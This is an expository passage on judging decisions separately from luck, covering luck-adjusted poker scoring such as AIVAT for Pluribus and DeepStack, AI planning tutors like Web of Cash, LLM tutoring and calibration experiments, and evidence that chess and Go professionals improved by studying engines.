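Bet A shows why. Suppose a program values a win at $25 and a loss at −$8, when they are really worth $30 and −$10. The average of its two values is $8.50, so it counts a win as $16.50 of good luck and a loss as $16.50 of bad luck. Subtracting the luck turns a win into 30 − 16.50 = $13.50 and a loss into −10 + 16.50 = $6.50. These average $10, the true value of the bet, and each is $3.50 away from it, compared with $20 for the raw results.

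Even absurd values leave the average right. If the program valued a win at $0 and a loss at $10, the adjusted results would be $35 and −$15. They still average $10, but they are further from it than the raw results were. So poor values add noise without favouring anyone. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved that the adjusted results are *unbiased*, meaning right on average, in any game where the probabilities of the chance events are known.

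In a second article, Zare (2000) tried the method on a one-point match in which the backgammon program Jellyfish beat another, Snowie. Jellyfish's result was +1 and its estimated luck was +0.865, which leaves +0.135 for skill, or an advantage of about 6.8 percentage points in the chance of winning. Snowie's own count of the errors favored Snowie by 0.8 points. Zare thought this biased count was probably nearer the truth for this match, because a single luck-adjusted result is still quite noisy.

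The adjustment is much more useful over a series of matches. Zare considered a program that should win 15 of 25 matches against him. Through luck alone, it would win 12 or fewer about 15% of the time and 18 or more another 15% of the time. Under assumptions he considered plausible, the luck-adjusted score would be equivalent to between 14 and 16 wins in 88% of such series. Getting the same precision from wins and losses would take more than ten times as many matches.

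### Poker and hidden cards

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a fair score has to account for what each of them could have known. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a hand in which Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Alice raises and Bob pays to stay in. The first three shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets from her. Zinkevich and colleagues still judge that Alice outplayed Bob, because the shared cards were unlucky for her and she lost less on the last round than most players would have.

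Some poker players review a hand by asking what they would have done with every card face up. Zinkevich and colleagues object that this standard is unrealistic and biased. Players who use it judge a decision with information they didn't have at the time, as people do when hindsight makes an outcome look obvious. In Zinkevich and colleagues' example, Bob would have folded at the start if he had seen Alice's jacks, but he couldn't see them, and they consider his call reasonable for someone in his position.

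Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, describe the most effective way so far of removing luck from poker results. AIVAT starts with the chips that an AI player won or lost and makes these changes:

- It corrects for the cards, as in the bet A example. If the AI got a card that improved its prospects by more than the average card would have, AIVAT subtracts the difference.
- It corrects for the AI's own random choices. A poker program has to vary its play, because opponents would simply fold if it bet only with its best hands. The researchers know how likely it was to make each choice, so they can treat the choice like another roll of the dice.
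- It averages over the other cards the AI might have held. The opponents couldn't see the AI's cards and would have acted in the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT can work out the result for each possible hand and weight it by how likely the AI was to have played that hand in that way.

Burch and colleagues proved that the method's result is unbiased, so a player can't look better by playing to suit the method. They tested it on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker. The *standard deviation* of the results, which measures how widely they spread around their average, fell from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards reduced it to 21.29.

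The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so the number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation. Reducing the standard deviation from 25.96 to 8.10 therefore cuts the number of hands needed to about a tenth ((25.96 / 8.10)² is about 10).

The adjusted result is also close to the unadjusted one when the sample is large enough to compare them. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports on 44,852 hands that the poker program DeepStack played against 33 professionals. Poker players measure their winnings in *big blinds*, the larger of two bets that players must make before they see their cards. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 22.0. After the AIVAT adjustment, the figure was 48.6, plus or minus 4.0.

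### The match that Pluribus lost and won

For Pluribus, another poker program, the raw and adjusted results pointed in opposite directions. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), it played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each against five human professionals. Each professional had won more than $1 million at poker.

| Pluribus, big blinds per 100 hands | Average | Standard error |
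|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| After AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |

Pluribus lost about 700 big blinds in chips. The *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average, was larger than the loss, so the raw score was compatible with anything from a large loss to a large win. By the adjusted score, Pluribus won at a rate that Brown and Sandholm call very high for this kind of poker.

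The evidence for that win was good but not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was better than break-even. Their p-value was 0.028, meaning that a program with no edge would do at least this well about 3% of the time. A test that also allowed for a loss would have given about 0.055, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. In a second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. The program won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. This second win makes luck a less likely explanation for both results.

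In *Playing the Player*, a white paper from a company that built a rival poker program, Paterson and Sanders (2025) call Pluribus's luck-adjusted win contentious and argue that the only real measure of success is the change in a player's bank balance. They mistakenly describe AIVAT as a score for how closely Pluribus followed a perfect player's strategy. AIVAT starts from the chips won or lost and removes luck, so an AI that played badly would get a bad score. But they are right that readers have to trust a calculation they can't see at the table.

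*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows how someone could abuse that trust. Kim and Sandholm, the latter of whom built Pluribus with Noam Brown, took the published hands from the match and let a computer choose the values of the situations after the results were known. With one set of values, all 14 players, human and machine, appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. That is impossible, because one player's winnings are another's losses, and poker players consider even 10 an immense rate. With other values, Kim and Sandholm could show with overwhelming statistical significance that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost.

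This doesn't contradict the proof that AIVAT is unbiased, because the proof assumes that nobody chooses the values to fit the results. Suppose someone takes bet A, loses $10, and only then assigns a value of $100 to a win and −$100 to a loss. Those values average zero, so the loss counts as $100 of bad luck, and the adjusted result is a $90 profit. Kim and Sandholm conclude that researchers must fix the values before they see the data. They add that the Pluribus result was correct and that they know of no study that broke this rule. People who review their own decisions easily break the rule by deciding after a bad result that the odds had been excellent.

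### How slowly results teach

These corrections matter in poker because a player who looks only at winnings learns very little from each hand. Suppose a player has a true edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and the results for blocks of 100 hands have a standard deviation of 90. Both figures are realistic. Brown and Sandholm call an edge of 4.8 very high, and Pluribus's raw score had a standard error of 8.8 over 10,000 hands, or 100 blocks, which implies a standard deviation of about 88 per block.

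After *n* blocks, the standard error of the player's average is 90 / √n. To tell the edge from zero with the usual 95% confidence, the player needs an average at least 1.96 standard errors above zero:

n = (1.96 × 90 / 5)² ≈ 1,244.7 blocks, or about 124,000 hands

At the pace of the Pluribus match, that would take about five months of daily play. The player would still have only a 50% chance of passing the test, since the measured average is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. For an 80% chance, the player needs about 254,000 hands.

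After 10,000 hands, this strong player would still be behind about 29% of the time. A losing player with an equally large disadvantage would be ahead just as often, and could easily mistake that luck for skill. If software removed luck as well as AIVAT did for Pluribus, the standard deviation would be about 25, and the same calculation would give roughly 9,600 hands.

Records of real play roughly match this arithmetic. Paterson and Sanders ran their program for 64,267 hands of online poker at tiny stakes and found that its winnings could differ by as much as 18 big blinds per 100 hands between stretches of 10,000 hands. They recommend samples of 50,000 to 200,000 hands. Their program won 3.0 big blinds per 100 hands after the site's fees. If its results varied as much as Pluribus's, the standard error would be about 3.5, so even 64,267 hands would be too few to show that it could beat the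 fees. Burch and colleagues note that a program called Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

A learner who gets only outcome feedback is in the same position as this poker player, but usually has far fewer than 124,000 decisions to learn from. Software that scores a choice by its value can give useful feedback after a single decision.

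### What the scores depend on

People are harder to score in this way than programs. AIVAT needs the probability that a player would have made each choice with each possible hand, which a program can supply but a person can't, so Brown and Sandholm could not use AIVAT to measure the individual professionals. Correcting only for the cards is possible for any player, but how much it helps depends on the game. In two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, White and Bowling used such a correction to cut the standard deviation by more than half. When Kim and Sandholm applied White and Bowling's method to the Pluribus hands without using the program's strategy, the standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5. Their own refinement, which gives less weight to hands whose values are uncertain, reduced it to 7.5 but may introduce a small bias.

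Outside games, the bigger difficulty is finding values to trust. In theory, a doctor's decision can be separated from luck just as a bet can. In the heart operation from the 1988 experiments, the patient's average age at death was 68.8 with surgery and 65 without it. If he dies during surgery at 55, the decision to operate lost nothing and the luck was −13.8 years. If he survives and lives to 70, the luck was +1.2 years.

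That works because the experimenters supplied the odds. A real physician can only estimate the risk for this patient, and the estimate may be wrong. If the true risk of death were 40% instead of 8%, surgery would give an average of 64 years and would be the worse choice. Software still using the 8% figure would keep scoring each operation as a sound decision and recording the extra deaths as bad luck. People could discover the mistake only by counting deaths over many patients.

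Process scores therefore depend on large numbers of results. Lichess based its winning chances on many finished games, and Pluribus developed its basic strategy by playing against itself for eight days on a 64-core server. Hospitals sometimes have records of thousands of similar operations, but a company usually considers a particular merger once, and few people choose a career often enough to measure what each option is worth. People may also disagree about what to count. The split for bets A and B assumes that every dollar matters equally, which isn't true for someone who can't afford to lose $10.

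Without reliable values, an organisation has to score the process by observable behaviour. The tournament researchers, for example, scored forecasters partly on how many news stories they opened.

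## Can an AI tutor teach people a better way of deciding?

A game can supply reliable values for every choice and a record of the player's thinking if it is simple enough for a computer to solve and players have to show their thinking as they play. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes such a game and an AI tutor that gives feedback on each step of a player's planning. Its experiments are the closest test yet of whether software can teach people a better decision process. The tutor is a program that works out the best way to plan, and it can't hold a conversation.

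### Thinking in the open

In the game, Web of Cash, a player guides a spider in three moves from the centre of a web to one of its outer ends. Each place the spider visits adds or subtracts virtual dollars. The amounts are hidden at first, but the player can pay $1 to click on a place and reveal its amount. The clicks stand in for thoughts. Nobody else can tell whether someone considering a job offer is picturing the first week or the career ten years on, but the game records every click.

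A place reached on the first move holds −4, −2, 2 or 4 dollars, one reached on the second holds −8, −4, 4 or 8, and an outer end holds −48, −24, 24 or 48. The four values in each set are equally likely. The last step matters most because its amounts are the largest. Callaway and colleagues had in mind choices such as whether to start a manuscript or watch a YouTube video, where the less pleasant beginning may lead to the better end.

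A player who moves without looking makes $0 on average. Suppose the player may click once before moving. If the click shows a gain at an outer end, the player goes there, and if it shows a loss, the player heads for another end, which is worth $0 on average. The click is therefore worth

0.25 × $48 + 0.25 × $24 − $1 = $17

The same calculation gives $2 for a place on the second move and $0.50 for one on the first. If the click reveals $24 at an outer end, checking another end is still worthwhile, because a one-in-four chance of finding $24 more is worth $6 and the click costs $1. Once the player has found $48, no other end can be worth more.

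The program does this calculation for any number of clicks. It treats planning itself as a series of choices, each of them either another click or the decision to stop and move. If a player knows *b* and takes step *c*, the value of that step is

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

Here *r* is the immediate cost or reward, *b′* is what the player knows afterwards, the maximum is over every possible next step *c′*, and E is the average over everything the click might reveal. The program starts from positions where nothing is left to click and works backwards. Psychologists call the resulting strategy *resource-rational* because it is the best available when the cost of thinking is included.

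The strategy for Web of Cash is to look at the outer ends first and, on finding $48, go straight there without checking the places on the way. If no end has $48 but one is better than all the others, the player should go to that one. The player should look at the earlier places only if the best ends tie, working backwards from the end.

### Feedback on each click

After every click, the tutor calculates how much the player gave up:

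loss = value of the best step − value of the step taken

This is the same subtraction that gave bet B a loss of $6. If there is a loss, the game freezes for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss, and the screen highlights the places the player should have looked at. A player who moves without looking at anything waits 42 seconds. The penalty doesn't depend on what the player finds, so someone who starts with a nearby place and finds $4 has to wait, while someone who starts with an outer end and finds −$48 does not.

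Callaway and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback, and it is a very pure form of process feedback. They compared it with practice without feedback and with *action feedback*, which evaluated only the player's first move. The program compared the best total the player could still reach after that move with the best total on the whole web, including amounts the player had never seen. Suppose a player's first click reveals $48 on the left and the player rightly goes left. If there is another $48 on the right with better amounts along the way, the program displays a message that the player should have gone right and makes the player wait. This judges the move by information the player didn't have, like reviewing a poker hand with every card face up.

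Each player practised for ten rounds and then took a test without feedback. In the scores below, 0 is the average for a path picked at random, and 100 is the score for the best strategy or, in the larger games, a close approximation to it.

| Test | People | Process feedback | Action feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight away | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game, straight away | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
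| Longer game, a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game in which every step matters equally | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 963 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the test on the same game, players who had received process feedback looked at an outer end first in 97.7% of rounds, compared with 66.1% for players who had only practiced and 64.5% for those who had received action feedback. Looking there first accounted for all of the process-feedback group's advantage.

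In the longer game, players routed an aeroplane through a network of airports. It took five moves instead of three, and each look cost $3. The advantage of process feedback over practice alone was 0.44 standard deviations straight after training and 0.69 a day later. Of the 297 people who trained for the delayed test, 248 came back, and drop-out rates were nearly the same in all three groups.

In the game where every step matters equally, amounts at all three distances came from the same range, so looking at the far end first was no longer the best strategy. The program worked out a more complicated strategy, which the tutor taught. Few people mastered it. After process feedback, 16.8% of choices followed a sophisticated strategy resembling the best one, compared with 0.6% after practice alone.

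These comparisons don't prove that judging the process works better than judging the choice, because the process group got feedback after every click and the action group only once a round. Still, ten rounds of feedback based on hindsight did no measurable good in the original game.

A further experiment, with 417 people, tested the two parts of the feedback separately and together. Players who got both the waiting times and the information about what they should have done scored 87.5, against 75.8 for those with no feedback. Players who got only the waiting times scored 77.7, and those who got only the information scored 71.8. Neither score differed significantly from that of the group with no feedback. Callaway and colleagues consider the waiting times especially important, but learners seem to have needed both.

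### The road trip

The road-trip experiment tested transfer to a task that looked different. Participants played a travel agent who had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport. They looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search engine, and each search took four seconds in an internet café that charged $0.25 a second. Hotels in ordinary cities all cost between $130 and $145. Among the airport cities, one had a hotel for $100 and the others charged $320 or more, so a good planner would check the airport cities first, as in Web of Cash.

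People who had trained with process feedback looked up an airport hotel first in 46.3% of rounds, about half as often as people with the same training showed the habit in the original game. The rate was 39.4% after either action feedback or practice alone, and 23.5% among people who had watched a video about making plans. The process feedback group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the practice group and 0.23 higher than the video group. It scored 0.08 higher than the action feedback group, but that difference was not significant.

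Participants made this modest gain with help. Before the road trip, the researchers told everyone in the three groups that had played Web of Cash that the game was a metaphor for life, and asked them to describe how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues think real-life gains would probably be smaller than 0.18, because both tasks were also part of a single online session. The business students who judged the motor-racing case after a debiasing game gained about 0.33 without such a hint. Lieder's research group, which has developed most of these tutors, acknowledges on its project page, UCLA's *Intelligent Cognitive Tutors*, that people rarely apply the strategies to tasks that look very different from the one they trained on.

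### When the information is unreliable

A click in Web of Cash reveals an exact value, which thinking about the future never does. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2023) used a game with noisy information instead. Players planned a flight across a map of 60 airports, and each look gave only a rough estimate of what an airport was worth. They could pay to look again and get a better estimate.

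The update is a weighted average, with more weight on whichever number is more precise. *Precision* here means one divided by the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a distant airport has an expected value of 0 with a standard deviation of 20, so its precision is 0.0025, and a reading has a typical precision of 0.005. If the reading says 30, the new estimate is

(0.0025 × 0 + 0.005 × 30) / (0.0025 + 0.005) = 20

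A second reading of 0 would lower the estimate to 12. The screen showed the updated estimates, so players did not have to calculate them. They had to decide where to look, whether to look again and when to stop.

The researchers recruited 330 people and excluded 37 under rules set in advance. During 12 rounds of training on maps of growing size, one group chose where to look next from a few options, which always included the best one, and the tutor corrected their mistakes. A second group had a dummy tutor with similar screens but random options and feedback. The rest practised alone. Everyone then planned ten flights without help.

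Callaway and colleagues had scored players by the money they made, averaged over many rounds so that luck would largely cancel out. Heindrich and colleagues removed luck from the score by using the expected value of each player's chosen route, given what that player had seen, minus the cost of looking. The median score was 22.67 after the tutor, 14.11 after the dummy and 11.46 after practice alone. The algorithm that supplied the tutor's strategy scored 22.41 on the same maps, so the trained players had matched it, although the researchers later found a better version of the algorithm.

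The tutored players mainly learned the order in which to look. Of them, 71.4% planned backwards from the destination in most rounds, compared with 43.1% of those given a dummy tutor and 16.1% of those who only practised. The tutored players were much worse at knowing when to check something twice. On a scale where 1 means agreeing with the algorithm about every repeated look, they averaged 0.18, and the other two groups averaged 0.09 or less.

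Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, found a similar weakness in a more realistic setting, based on an Iranian financial institution's real choice between five projects. Six advisers of varying reliability could rate each project on six criteria, and a player could buy at most five ratings before choosing. The best strategy the program found was to ask one of the two most reliable advisers about the most important criterion, for one project after another. When a project got the top mark, the player should ask the other reliable adviser for a second opinion and choose the project if the marks agreed.

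After ten rounds of practice, the 301 participants played ten rounds unaided. The tutored group outscored the untutored group by 0.35 standard deviations and a group with a dummy tutor by 0.31. On a scale where buying ratings at random scores 0, the tutored group scored 0.33, the other two groups about 0, and the algorithm 1.17. The tutored group began 56% of its rounds with a sensible question, and the untutored group 33%. But after a top mark, tutored players went back for the second opinion in only 11% of the rounds where they should have, and untutored players in 7%.

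A second opinion matters for judging by process because one adviser's top mark is often partly luck, like a fund manager's brilliant year. A player who accepts the mark without checking treats it as proof of quality. The tutors were much more successful at teaching people where to start looking than at teaching them to question a high mark.

### Advice that stays on the screen

The same research programme also produced written advice. As with the tutors, software works out the best planning strategy, and it then translates that strategy into plain English instructions. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) first tested which format people could follow. Half of the 42 participants got a flowchart for deciding whether each click was allowed, and the other half got step-by-step instructions. Participants' clicks matched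 the strategy 69% of the time with the flowchart and 85% with the instructions.

In one experiment, 109 people planned road trips and chose mortgages, and about half of them received step-by-step advice. For the mortgages, the advice was to look first at the interest rates furthest in the future, which applied for 25 of the 31 years. People with the advice picked the cheapest mortgage 80.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those without it. On the road trips, where the score was the money left from a $500 budget, people with the advice averaged 276 points and those without it averaged 237.

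Those are large gains, but the advice stayed on the screen throughout, so they show improvement only while people had help. Becker and colleagues say the experiment could not determine whether people understood why the strategy worked or simply followed the instructions.

In the road trips, some people may have kept or dropped the method depending on whether it had just worked, which would suggest outcome bias. After rounds in which people found the cheap airport hotel, 74.7% of their early searches in the next round were for airport hotels, compared with 23.2% after other rounds. But people had to look at airport hotels to find the cheap one, so the difference may only show that those who already used the method kept using it.

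### What about chatbots?

All these tutors depend on a game that a program can solve. A chatbot could discuss any decision a person describes, which makes it the more obvious candidate for teaching judgement. To settle whether it can, researchers would have a large language model coach people in estimating odds or weighing reasons, then test them weeks later without it. Nobody seems to have published such a trial by late 2026.

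Some experiments come close to testing this. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI's effects on human skill, lists one by Conlon and Schwardmann in which 1,500 people worked on 30 economic decisions while able to talk to either an ordinary LLM or one more inclined to agree with the user. The economists measured how accurate people's choices were and how far they converged immediately after each decision, so the experiment can show how a chatbot affects a choice but not whether anyone learned to choose better.

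In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) did test people after their access to an LLM tutor ended, but on algebra rather than decision-making. They recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the fence around a field, and gave each of them three practice problems. After each answer, people saw either the correct equation alone, the correct equation with a standard explanation, an explanation the LLM had written for their particular mistake, or a chat in which the LLM withheld the answer and led them to it with questions.

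The question-based chat worked best. People who used it corrected 64% of their errors during the chat, and they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on test questions like the practised ones than people who had read either kind of explanation. It took them nearly twice as long. Explanations tailored to the mistake worked no better than standard ones. The researchers had predicted that the chat would not be worthwhile.

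Asher and colleagues also describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, in 18 middle schools. It raised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Students used it in just 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. The algebra chat, by contrast, opened automatically after every answer, and the planning tutors intervened at each wrong click. A chatbot for decisions would probably also have to give feedback without being asked, since people who are content with a lucky result have no reason to ask what was wrong with their reasoning.

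But the researchers had given the algebra tutor the correct equation, whereas a chatbot discussing whether someone should change jobs would have to estimate the odds itself.

### Learning how sure to be

An AI may be able to teach people by example to estimate odds. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and stated the probability that each was cancerous. They judged 100 pictures, learning the right answer after each one, and then practised with an AI's prediction shown after every judgement. Finally, they judged 120 pictures without seeing the AI's predictions or the answers.

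The AI was an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of which were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only whether it had classified the image as cancerous.

Only the cautious version improved people's calibration. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Someone who is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure has an error of (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, about where all three groups began. The error fell to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, as if that person now claimed to be 90% sure, and hardly changed in the other two groups.

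The group with the cautious AI did not become noticeably better than the others at telling the cells apart. All three groups started at about 70% correct and improved by roughly three percentage points. Members of the cautious AI group mostly learned to make less extreme claims, and there was little sign that they learned which cells were hard.

This result is a problem for anyone designing a tutor. The best-calibrated display described the AI accurately, but a novice who copies an expert's confidence becomes overconfident. When a program is nearly always right, showing its near-certain probabilities also amounts to telling people the answer, and earlier research had found that such outcome feedback does not teach calibration. These novices had still been badly overconfident after seeing a hundred pictures with the right answers. The AI that taught them something about uncertainty understated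 its own confidence.

### Would the learners judge someone else this way?

The planning tutors changed how people decided, almost completely in the original game. Whether they also changed how people *judge* decisions is a separate question. Suppose two people play Web of Cash, where each click to look at a place costs $1. Ann looks at one nearby place, finds $4 and sets off in that direction. By luck, she passes $8 on the way and ends on $48, so she makes $59 after paying for her click. Ben looks at three outer ends, finds −$24, −$48 and then $48, and heads for the $48. He loses $4 and $8 on the way, so he makes $33 after paying for his three clicks.

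Ben planned perfectly, and Ann would have sat through two penalties, one for looking in the wrong place and one for moving too soon. A person who judges by process would rather have Ben play the next round. Callaway and colleagues never asked their trained players to make this kind of choice, and neither did the researchers who built the later tutors, because they all measured only the learner's own play.

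There is some reason to expect trained players to choose Ben. For ten rounds, the tutor had penalised them for bad clicks that turned out well and not for good clicks that turned out badly. Few people get such consistent practice in judging a decision separately from its result. Players would also see from the recorded clicks what Ann and Ben had been thinking, which people judging real decisions rarely know.

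But players could do well in the tests without having the standard. They only needed to learn to look at the far end first, and that habit accounted for the whole advantage in the original game. In a follow-up experiment, trained players kept using the strategy in an environment where it was not especially effective. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the players had learned a concrete strategy from the feedback rather than the structure of the game that made it a good one.

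A player with only the habit might well prefer Ben to Ann, but for the wrong reason. In the game where every step matters equally, looking at the far ends first is no longer the best plan. Someone who rated Ben higher for doing so there would correctly ignore the results but still misjudge the decision.

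## Do chess and Go players learn judgement from engines?

People who trained on Web of Cash got ten rounds of feedback on a game they had never seen. Chess players have chosen to practise with computers since the 1970s, and many love the game. Professional Go players have studied with programs stronger than any human since 2017. These players have had far more feedback on their decisions than anyone in a laboratory, so if such feedback teaches people to look past results, they should have learned to do so.

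Chess players also have good reason to trust engines. Riedl and Bogert calculate that even at his peak, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, could have expected to win about 12 games in 1,000 against the engine Stockfish 16.

### Early chess computers

Companies began selling chess computers in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union mostly had to wait until after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to compare players with and without access to the machines. Western European players improved from 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up from 1989. The working version of the paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games, but the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's summary gives over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

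Much else changed for Soviet players around 1989, and greater freedom to travel might also have improved their chess. But early chess computers were more useful opponents for someone playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. This helps to rule out political change as the explanation, since it would not have helped players more with one colour than the other.

Only players weaker than the chess computers of the day improved, and those who lived in places with few chess events gained more. Players with access to a computer also entered fewer tournaments, so the computers seem to have replaced scarce human opponents. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as training partners but not necessarily instructors. Players mostly learned how the computer replied and who won, so these gains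 are better evidence that practice helps than that process feedback does.

Training with computers also made players less successful at exploiting human opponents' blunders. People lose concentration and blunder, but computers don't get tired, so players who practised with them met fewer blunders.

### Go before and after the evaluations

A modern program can also score every move a player considers, and Go professionals got this kind of feedback quite suddenly. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professionals could study its moves, but they couldn't see how it rated the alternatives. Leela Zero, a free program that anyone could run, came out in October 2017. It showed each side's chance of winning, how a different move would change that chance, and how the program would reply.

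Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the 19 months between these events to work out what players had learned from. They took 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020, and calculated for each one

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

Leela Zero estimated the chance of winning after each professional's move and after its own preferred move. On average, the professionals' choices lowered their chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points per move compared with the engine's. The planning tutor made the same kind of comparison after each click in Web of Cash.

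The gap between professional Go players and Go programs hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It shrank markedly once players could see a program's evaluations, but almost entirely in the first 50 moves. Play did not visibly improve between moves 51 and 140. Professionals whose military service kept them from using the programs did not improve at all.

The three researchers conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning, not just from its moves. The timing is consistent with this, but Leela Zero also gave every professional a superhuman program to practise against, and AlphaGo's ideas may have taken more than 19 months to spread. The comparison with soldiers is also confounded, because soldiers have less time to study Go by any method.

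Professionals may not use programs during a match, so their games test how well they play unaided. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional broke this rule by secretly using a program in an online match, and later confessed. On the same measure, her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her other 51 matches.

Choi and colleagues found an improvement in a larger group, 1,241 professionals who played 24,973 major games between 2015 and 2019. Before the release of the first open program in 2017, their moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Most of the improvement came from avoiding bad moves. Players made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and the worst mistake in each game became smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals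 more than stronger ones.

Choi and colleagues point out that the program can show a player whether a choice was good or poor but doesn't explain why. A professional who wins a game can still learn from the program that move 30 lost eight points.

### Did they just memorise the moves?

A player could close the gap with a program by memorising its moves, without getting better at judging positions. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million professional Go moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to rate each move against the best alternative. Move quality barely rose for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

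About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left those out, the rest still improved by a similar amount, which players could not have achieved by copying the best move. Move quality also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, and in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before.

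Players also became more adventurous. The researchers identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game on record. Before strong programs arrived, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality scale. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so the difference almost disappeared.

Simple copying can't explain all this, but memory may still explain much of it. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, and a position can be new even when every corner is familiar. A professional who has learned a hundred corner sequences from a program will play better in positions that are new to both. That would also help explain why the Korean professionals improved in the opening but not in the middle of the game, where fights spread across the board and little repeats.

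Whichever it was, the professionals now make better decisions without help. These findings don't cover how they rate a decision after the game.

### A move and the reason for it

AlphaGo's moves alone did little for professionals, and a small experiment suggests that beginners also gain little from moves without explanations. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had 60 chess novices play nine short endgames a day for three days. In the middle three games each day, one group got no help, another saw the best move highlighted, as in many chess apps, and the other two saw the best move with a sentence giving a reason for it. All groups played the other six games unaided.

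The reasons came from Stockfish's scoring, which adds up factors such as how many legal moves a player has and how safe the king is. Das and Chernova's program picked the factors that counted most and put them into words. For one of the two groups, it could also mention captures, checks and imminent checkmates, which were not among the scoring factors.

In the unaided games, players who had seen only the highlighted moves did no better than players who had had no help. Players who got the fuller reasons won significantly more often than either group, but their average move was significantly better only when compared with players who had no help. Their advantage over the group with the plainer reasons was not significant. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from highlighted moves.

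In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans. They kept those that contained something missing from human games and that they could teach to another program. They then picked positions that illustrated each pattern and used them as puzzles.

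The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles on their own, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group, so nobody knows how grandmasters who hadn't seen AlphaZero's calculations would have done on the second set. The two sets contained different puzzles, which the researchers acknowledge may have varied in difficulty. The player who improved most had started at zero, and was probably also unlucky on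 the first test.

The players' comments are more interesting than their scores because some show a grandmaster understanding the reason for a move. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game now worked. After reading the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained what the pawn move had changed. This player found none of the four solutions involving that idea in the first set and two of four in the second.

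But in the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

### Which games players choose to review

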